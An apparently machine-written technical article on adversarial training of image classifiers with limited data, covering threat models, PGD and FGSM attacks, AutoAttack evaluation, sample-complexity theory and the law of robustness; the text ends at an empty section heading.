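# Adversarial training with limited data: when it helps, when it hurts, and what it costs in clean accuracy

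## What is adversarial training, and how is its success measured?

Adversarial training prepares machine-learning models for inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause mistakes. It alters each training example, within set limits, to raise the current model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) as much as possible, then fits the model to the altered version. Standard training uses the examples unaltered. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

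In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and changed the pixel values up or down by the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart, but GoogLeNet labelled the new one "gibbon". Such an input is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack.

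Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a classifier adds up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. This total shift grows with $n$ while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, and even a tiny colour image has thousands of pixel values.

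### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Work on adversarial training usually makes assumptions about goals and knowledge that favour the attacker: any wrong label counts as success, and the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. Only the attacker's capabilities remain to be specified, so in practice "threat model" mostly means the set $\Delta$ of alterations $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an image $x$.

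Usually $\Delta$ contains every alteration up to some size $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can change every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot.

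Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 integers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value by up to eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range.

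The usual $\ell_2$ budget on the same images is 0.5, and each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, the $\ell_\infty$ limit, produces an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. An $\ell_2$ attacker could instead move a single value by 127 levels, while the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows only 8.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, that the field chose these budgets so that no allowed alteration should change an image's true label. An alteration that leaves the true label unchanged is called a consistent perturbation. The assumption that every allowed alteration is consistent is only roughly right at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024)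 had people label attacked CIFAR-10 images in a small study, and estimated that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. If that estimate holds, a classifier as good as a person would score near 90% on this test, so 100% is the wrong target.

### Clean error and robust error

Let $f$ be a classifier and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ the test images with their true labels. Then

$$\text{clean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big] \qquad\qquad \text{robust error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) \neq y_i\big]$$

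where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Because of the maximum, an image counts as a robust error if even one allowed alteration defeats the classifier. Changing nothing is always allowed, so robust error can never be lower than clean error. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are what remains when one subtracts each error from 100%. Some papers, such as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write "standard error" for clean error.

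A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top-ranked model has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Most robust models are well below that. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 robust models on the leaderboard and got 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points below that of standard models with the same or a closely related architecture.

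All these figures are measured at one budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the whole curve $\rho(\varepsilon)$, the share of test images for which the smallest successful alteration is larger than $\varepsilon$. The curve starts at clean accuracy when $\varepsilon = 0$ and falls at a different rate for each model, so two curves can cross and the models' ranking can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the leaderboard's $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places.

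### The training objective

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

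Here $D$ is the distribution the images come from; in practice, one averages over the training set. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no allowed alteration could fool the model.

Training alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of images, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging $\delta$ for each image. It then computes how the loss at $x + \delta$ depends on the weights and adjusts them to lower it. Because this changes the model, the algorithm has to search again for the next batch. The weight update ignores the way $\delta$ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, provided $\delta$ is a true maximiser. Neural networks satisfy neither condition exactly, but Mądry and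 colleagues found that the worst-case training loss still fell steadily. Later variants such as TRADES keep a clean-loss term and add a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack.

### One attack on two pixels

For a neural network the inner maximisation has no formula, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). With an $\ell_\infty$ budget one PGD update is

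$$\delta^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

For example, take an image with only two pixels, of brightness 100 and 150, whose true label is "cat". A linear classifier computes the score $s = -0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 28.6$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The clean image scores 3.6, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". Let the budget be 8 brightness levels and the step size 2, the values that Bartoldson and colleagues use. PGD starts from a random alteration within the budget, say $(+7, +3)$, which lowers the score to 1.1.

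1. Compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. For the loss $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ it is $(+0.10, -0.025)$ at the starting point. Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, and so does darkening the second, though less.
2. Keep only the signs, $(+1, -1)$. Every pixel has its own allowance under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so even a pixel with little influence is worth moving as far as possible.
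3. Take a step of 2 levels in those directions, which turns the alteration into $(+9, +1)$.
4. Project back into the allowed set. The first pixel has moved by 9 and the budget is 8, so the alteration becomes $(+8, +1)$. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, also require the attacked pixels to stay within the valid brightness range, which they do here.

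Repeating the update gives the following path.

| PGD step | Alteration | Attacked pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (+7, +3) | (107, 153) | 1.1 | cat |
| 1 | (+8, +1) | (108, 151) | 0.5 | cat |
| 2 | (+8, −1) | (108, 149) | 0.3 | cat |
| 3 | (+8, −3) | (108, 147) | 0.1 | cat |
| 4 | (+8, −5) | (108, 145) | −0.1 | dog |
| 5 | (+8, −7) | (108, 143) | −0.3 | dog |
| 6 | (+8, −8) | (108, 142) | −0.4 | dog |

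After six steps the alteration is in a corner of the allowed square, and further steps leave it there. With an $\ell_2$ budget, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole alteration to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image:

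$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the toy case, FGSM reaches (108, 142) in one step, the same point that PGD reached in six. For a linear classifier, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst allowed alteration exactly. This alteration lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $8 \times 0.5 = 4.0$, which takes the score from 3.6 to −0.4.

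In the same example, the loss on the clean image is 0.03, so standard training on it would barely change the weights. The loss on the attacked image is 0.91, and to reduce it, adversarial training has to raise the clean score above 4.0 or find weights whose absolute values have a smaller sum.

Training with random noise protects a network far less than training on attack images of the same perturbation size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. Adding noise to each pixel during training left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Noise rarely makes an example harder to classify because random increases and decreases in pixel values mostly cancel in a weighted sum.

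In a neural network, the gradient changes from one point of the allowed set to the next, so one long step can miss the worst alteration. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the designers of FGSM aimed for speed rather than the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD at 8/255 and reported accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

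### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

The network was the same in all four tests, and only the attack improved. A successful attack proves that an image belongs among the robust errors, but a failed attack doesn't prove the image is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because proving it requires showing that no attack works. Computing the true value is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods, which prove that certain images are safe, give lower bounds, but these are often far too low.

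Mądry and colleagues thought PGD gave a fairly tight upper bound on robust accuracy. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses were nearly all alike, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but not for many other defences.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. The toy classifier can show the problem with the loss. Multiplying its weights and constant by 1,000 leaves every answer the same, but the score at PGD's starting point becomes 1,100, and the gradient there is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no sign to follow, so it doesn't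 move, and the classifier looks robust when it isn't. Something similar happened with a real CIFAR-10 network in their tests. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% when they added other attacks.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same when all scores grow by a common factor;
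- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tried it on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to 0%, while that of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, two groups that run it on the same model should get nearly the same result. This makes it well suited to a leaderboard, and RobustBench uses it to rank models.

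AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the leaderboard, one model, MeanSparse, drops from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a different attack, and another drops from 71.28% to 64.20%. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack gives no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack, and their own sets of attacks matched or beat it on up to 10 of 13 defences under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A gap of a point or two between models from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust, but large gaps, such as the one between 0% and 70%, are reliable evidence.

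### Three things that can run short

"Limited data" most naturally means few labelled examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 500. The CIFAR-10 training set is large enough for good clean accuracy, but good robust accuracy takes more data. The top model on the leaderboard trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

Adversarial training can be limited by compute as well as by data. Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as a standard one. Someone with enough labelled images may therefore still have to train on weaker attacks, such as FGSM.

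Training can also include too few kinds of attack. The objective above covers one set $\Delta$ and does not ensure robustness to attacks outside it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) includes attacks that no small norm budget describes, such as falling snow with flakes optimised to mislead the classifier. Light optimised snow did more damage than heavy random snow. A model can be trained on millions of images with ample compute and still never be exposed to attacks like these.

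## Why does robustness take more data than clean accuracy?

A training set can contain enough information for a model to label clean inputs well but far too little for it to resist an attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly.

### The Gaussian model

The Gaussian model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The vector $\theta$ is unknown and describes the data, not a network's weights. Each input has $d$ values, which you can think of as pixels, and is its class centre plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel.

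Suppose that $d$ = 1,000,000, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1, and $\sigma$ is 20.6. The noise in each pixel is then about twenty times as large as the signal, so a single pixel gives almost no information about the class. But a classifier that knew $\theta$ and added up all the pixels would almost never be wrong.

A learner has to estimate $\theta$. The simplest way is to average the $n$ training examples, after reversing the sign of those from class $-1$:

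$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a new input, $y(w \cdot x)$ is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, and the answer is right if it is positive. As in the two-pixel example, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ can lower this score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$. Therefore

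$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives clean accuracy.

With one training example, $w\cdot\theta$ is about 1,000,000 and $\|w\|_2$ is about 20,600. Without an attack, the fraction is 2.35, so clean accuracy is 99.1%. But $\|w\|_1$ is about 16.5 million, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can subtract 8.2 million from a score that averages 1 million. Robust accuracy is practically zero, whereas a classifier that always gave the same answer would get 50%.

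Only about 52% of the weights have the right sign at this point. This does little harm on clean inputs because the errors in a million weights mostly cancel. But an attacker moves each pixel against its own weight, so the errors add up.

More examples make the weights less noisy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, robust accuracy passes one half once the average absolute weight drops below 2.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
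|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.46 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 5.26 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 2.46 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 80 | 2.01 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.83 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 120 | 1.71 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are typical values. The crossing point is at 81 examples, and near it a different draw of training examples shifts robust accuracy by a percentage point or two. Reaching 99% robust accuracy takes about 107 examples. A classifier that knew $\theta$ would have nearly perfect robust accuracy at this budget, so the task itself is not what limits robust accuracy.

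The general scaling takes two steps. One example gives 99% clean accuracy as long as $\sqrt{d}/\sigma^2$ is at least about 2.3, so $\sigma^2$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. When the weights are mostly noise, their average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the condition $w\cdot\theta > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ becomes

$$n > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

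In the worked case, the approximation gives 68 examples. The exact figure is higher because the approximation ignores what the signal adds to $\|w\|_1$. Doubling the perturbation budget quadruples the number of examples needed, and so does multiplying the number of pixels by sixteen. The gap disappears at very small budgets. At $\varepsilon = 0.008$, the classifier trained on one example still has about 98% robust accuracy.

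### Why a better algorithm does not help much

The result so far covers one simple classifier, but the main theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, whatever classifier it produces and however much computing power it has. They draw $\theta$ at random, because an algorithm with $\theta$ built in would need no data, and let $\sigma$ grow as $d^{1/4}$. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/d)$, so the classifier can do hardly better than one that always gives the same answer. The amount of data that averaging needs is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

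The proof constructs an attack that ignores the classifier. Given the training examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is their sign-corrected average shrunk towards zero:

$$\mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w$$

As far as anyone can tell from those examples, new inputs of class $+1$ are scattered around $\mu$ and those of class $-1$ around $-\mu$, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts $\mu$ from inputs of class $+1$ and adds it to inputs of class $-1$. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so nothing learned from the training set can separate them. The attack stays within budget if no coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and with few examples every coordinate is small.

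If $\theta$ is drawn at random and $d$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ are as in the worked case, their formula implies that any algorithm's expected robust error is nearly 50% with three examples and at least 40% with four. This lower bound falls quickly with more examples. The logarithmic factor leaves open whether some other method could succeed with, say, thirty. Later papers extended the result from $\ell_\infty$ to other norms and made the bounds tight, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022).

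### Black-and-white images are an easier case

Schmidt and colleagues also found a distribution for which robustness requires no additional data. In their Bernoulli model, every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class pattern with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tau$. With a million pixels and $\tau = 0.039$, each pixel matches about 54% of the time, and one example again gives 99% clean accuracy.

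Linear classifiers still need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a log factor, to be robust when the budget $\varepsilon$ is comparable to $\tau$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, about 0.12 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data.

Thresholding each pixel before classification removes the need for extra data. It replaces the pixel with $+1$ if its value is zero or more and with $-1$ otherwise. An attacker who can move a pixel by less than 1 cannot push it across zero, so thresholding restores the original image exactly. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy for every budget below 1, and one example is enough for both. Thresholding fails on Gaussian data because the classes differ by small shifts in continuous values, and the attacker can make the same kind of shift.

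MNIST digits are close to the Bernoulli case because most of their pixels are almost black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, the network reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this change brought the network close to the best published robustness of the time. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. A defence that works with little data on MNIST may depend on the near-binary pixels, so its success there is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

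### What happened on real images

The same paper measured how accuracy grows with training set size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The researchers drew random subsets with equal shares of each class, so that each larger subset included the smaller ones, and trained networks on them with several PGD budgets. They then tested every network with 20-step PGD and kept the best result for each subset size and test budget.

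On all three datasets, a given robust accuracy took considerably more images to reach than the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for the curves to flatten. Its clean accuracy levelled off well before its robust accuracy. The curves come from 2018 networks and training methods, so they do not rule out a method that needs fewer images. Each point is the better result from standard or adversarial training, so the curves also do not show which works better at a given sample size.

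The paper started from a failure on CIFAR-10. A wide residual network, adversarially trained on the full training set, classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. This drop in robust accuracy from training to test images is called the robust generalisation gap. On MNIST, the gap was small and robust test accuracy was around 90%.

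That 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018 and is now out of date. But the top leaderboard model relies on extra synthetic images, which fits the original diagnosis that 50,000 images were too few.

### Robust learning in the worst case

Two papers seem to contradict the idea that robustness takes more data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever alterations the threat model allows. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) independently proves the same for the case where some classifier in the family makes no robust errors.

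When a guarantee has to hold for every possible data distribution, the number of examples it requires depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the family of classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If the family contains a perfect classifier, reaching an error of $\eta$ takes on the order of $v/\eta$ examples, with or without an attacker.

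For linear classifiers on a million pixels, $v$ is a million, and reaching 1% error takes on the order of 100 million examples. In the Gaussian model, about 107 examples were enough for 99% robust accuracy, and one was enough for 99% clean accuracy. Favourable data can thus greatly reduce the number of examples needed for clean learning while helping robust learning much less, and a worst-case bound doesn't reflect such differences. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with the distribution-specific data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues found.

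The theorems also depend on the training method. Both papers treat adversarial training as an approximate way of finding the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already shown that this approach can fail for certain families of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1, however many examples there are. The new algorithms train many such classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. An alteration that fools one classifier often doesn't fool the others, and it must fool about half of them to change the vote.

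Montasser proved that the number of classifiers in the vote sometimes has to grow exponentially with $v$, and that additional examples cannot make up for having too few classifiers. Neither paper tests whether voting would narrow the robust generalisation gap of real networks, but Hanneke and Shaeiri propose it as an experiment.

### The law of robustness is about model size

Data may not be the only thing in short supply. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level, they proved that, up to log factors and a term for how closely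 it fits,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ labels. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about $nd$.

The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres, among others, have this property. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $K$ therefore fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of bounded size can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$. Rearranging this gives the law.

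Schmidt and colleagues' bound limits what a model of any size can learn from $n$ examples, so a larger model doesn't get around it. Bubeck and Sellke's law limits how smoothly a model of a given size can fit $n$ examples. More data tightens this limit for a model of that size, since $n$ is in the numerator.

If every pixel value counts as a dimension, $nd$ for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. The relevant dimension is probably much smaller, because real images fill only a small part of pixel space. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST and predicted that robust networks would need between one and ten million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks had become robust at somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, with about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more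 than the robust networks of the time had. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative", and the MNIST match depends heavily on the choice of dimension.

Later work shows how much depends on the assumptions:

- Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and obtained the weaker bound $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which about $n$ parameters might be enough. They note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the CIFAR-10 training set.
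- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for some distributions with heavier tails, given an additional condition on the model's capacity.
- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks, at the price of a logarithmic factor. With three layers the limit is necessary, as Bubeck and Sellke had shown with a counterexample.
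- von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a version for classifiers, using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary in place of the Lipschitz constant. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their measures of this kind of stability grew with network width.

None of these results is directly about robust accuracy on new images. The law links smoothness to error on the training set, and Bubeck and Sellke called its relation to robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a start on this problem by proving that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must have a robust generalisation gap. This result gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, the same order as a bound Wu and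 colleagues had found for models of any size. Among functions with small robust loss, it also depends on the perturbation budget.

This only modestly helps explain the gap on images. With CIFAR-10's sample size and pixel count, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so it imposes practically no constraint. The new bounds cover only squared loss and do not include the number of parameters, and the paper has no experiments. The guaranteed gap is also largest when the budget is zero and shrinks as the budget grows, so it cannot explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 was so much larger than the clean one.

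### How far the simple models apply to images

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) review 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They conclude that accurate and robust models need more examples than models that are only accurate, but they criticise most of the theory for relying on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The Gaussian model, for example, has noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Taken literally, the $\sqrt{d}$ formula would require twice as many photographs whenever the resolution doubled in each direction, even if the new pixels only repeated the old ones.

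Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why their bound might not apply to real images. The noise $\sigma$ may be much smaller than the model assumes. An algorithm may also have prior knowledge that suits photographs, such as the knowledge built into the convolutional layers of an image network, so it need not work for most possible values of $\theta$. Their theorem bounds only the number of labelled examples, and unlabelled images can supply some of the same information.

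The Gaussian model proves that high clean accuracy can coexist with a severe shortage of data for robustness, even when a robust classifier exists. The evidence that CIFAR-10 has such a shortage comes from experiments, which showed a 50-point gap between training and test images and, later, gains from additional data. The theory and these experiments don't give a reliable estimate of how many images would be enough.

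## When does adversarial training on few examples help, and when does it hurt?

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples any method needs to become robust. A narrower question, for someone with only 50 or 500 images, is whether adversarial training on them will give a lower robust error than standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that for some attacks and small training sets it gives a higher robust error, even when the training attack is the same as the attack the model will face.

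### Directed attacks

A directed attack uses its perturbation budget to remove the information that identifies the class, as when a sticker covers part of a stop sign or a shadow falls on a bird. For any model with low clean error, the most damaging alteration is then close to the one that would most damage a perfect classifier.

Norm-bounded attacks often make whatever pixel changes a particular model is sensitive to. These changes may have almost nothing to do with the object, and a person usually can't see them. Directed attacks are visible, but Clarysse and colleagues kept theirs weak enough that a person still recognises the object, so they remain consistent perturbations.

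### A linear example

Their theorem is about linear classifiers and artificial data with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first coordinate of every input is $y\,r/2$, where $r$ is the distance between the classes, so its sign always gives the class. The other $d-1$ coordinates are normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and carry no information about the class. The attacker can shift the first coordinate by up to $\varepsilon < r/2$, which is too little to change its sign. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would therefore make no mistakes, with or without an attack.

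The learner isn't told which coordinate matters. Standard training picks the linear classifier with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier. Adversarial training picks the linear classifier whose margin is widest after the attack.

Take $r = 12$, $\sigma = 1$, $d = 1000$ and $n = 50$ training examples. Fifty points in 999 noise dimensions are so far apart that some direction in the noise puts every one of them on its correct side, at a distance of about

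$$\gamma \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{999}{50}} \approx 4.47$$

This is an accident of the training set. The position of a new input along the same direction is random, with standard deviation 1.

The widest-margin classifier weights the signal and this accidental direction in proportion to the margin each provides. After standard training, the weights are $r/2 = 6$ for the signal and 4.47 for the noise. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 in effect moves every training point 4.5 closer to the boundary along the first coordinate. This reduces the signal's margin to 1.5 but leaves the noise's at 4.47, so the classifier relies mostly on the noise.

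Now suppose that an attacker with the same budget of 4.5 alters new inputs. The attack leaves 1.5 of the signal.

- After standard training, the signal contributes 6 × 1.5 = 9 to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 4.47. The answer is wrong if the noise falls more than 2.01 standard deviations below its mean, which happens for 2.2% of inputs.
- After adversarial training, the signal contributes only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 0.50 standard deviations. The answer is wrong for 30.7% of inputs.

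With $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ for the training budget and $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ for the test budget, the general formula is

$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

By the theorem, if $n < d-1$, this holds with probability one for some positive $\gamma$ that depends on the training set. Robust error therefore rises with every increase in the training budget, whatever the test budget, so the best training budget is zero. Clean error rises too, since it is the robust error at $\varepsilon_{\text{te}} = 0$.

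With 500 examples, $\gamma$ is about 1.41, and robust error is 5.6% after adversarial training and about one in ten billion after standard training. Ten times as much data reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

The square root only approximates $\gamma$. The approximation hardly matters for $n = 50$, where the bounds that Clarysse and colleagues prove put robust error, with 95% probability, between 0.2% and 6% after standard training and between 23% and 35% after adversarial training. For $n = 500$, the same bounds only place robust error after adversarial training between 0 and 19%. In high dimensions, the margin of random points is known more exactly. It is about 1.03 at $n = 500$, which gives a robust error near 1.5% instead of 5.6%.

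The harm from adversarial training is largest at intermediate sample sizes. With only five examples, standard training also fails to learn the signal. Its robust error is 26%, compared with 44% for adversarial training, a smaller gap than at 50 examples. Adversarial training needs about 80 examples, sixteen times as many, to match the robust error of standard training with five. Unlike Schmidt and colleagues' comparison, this one uses the same robust error as the target for both methods.

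The result also covers an attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The attacker does best to use the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. If the signal is strong enough, that is the first coordinate, so the attack becomes a directed one even though the attacker isn't told where the signal is.

In this model, more data can let adversarial training match standard training but never beat it. The theorem only covers training sets of up to $n = d-1$ examples. With many more examples than dimensions, no direction in the noise separates the training set, so both methods find the first coordinate and make no errors. The model therefore can't explain why adversarial training would ever do better than standard training, and the evidence for a benefit on larger training sets comes from experiments.

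### Clean error and susceptibility

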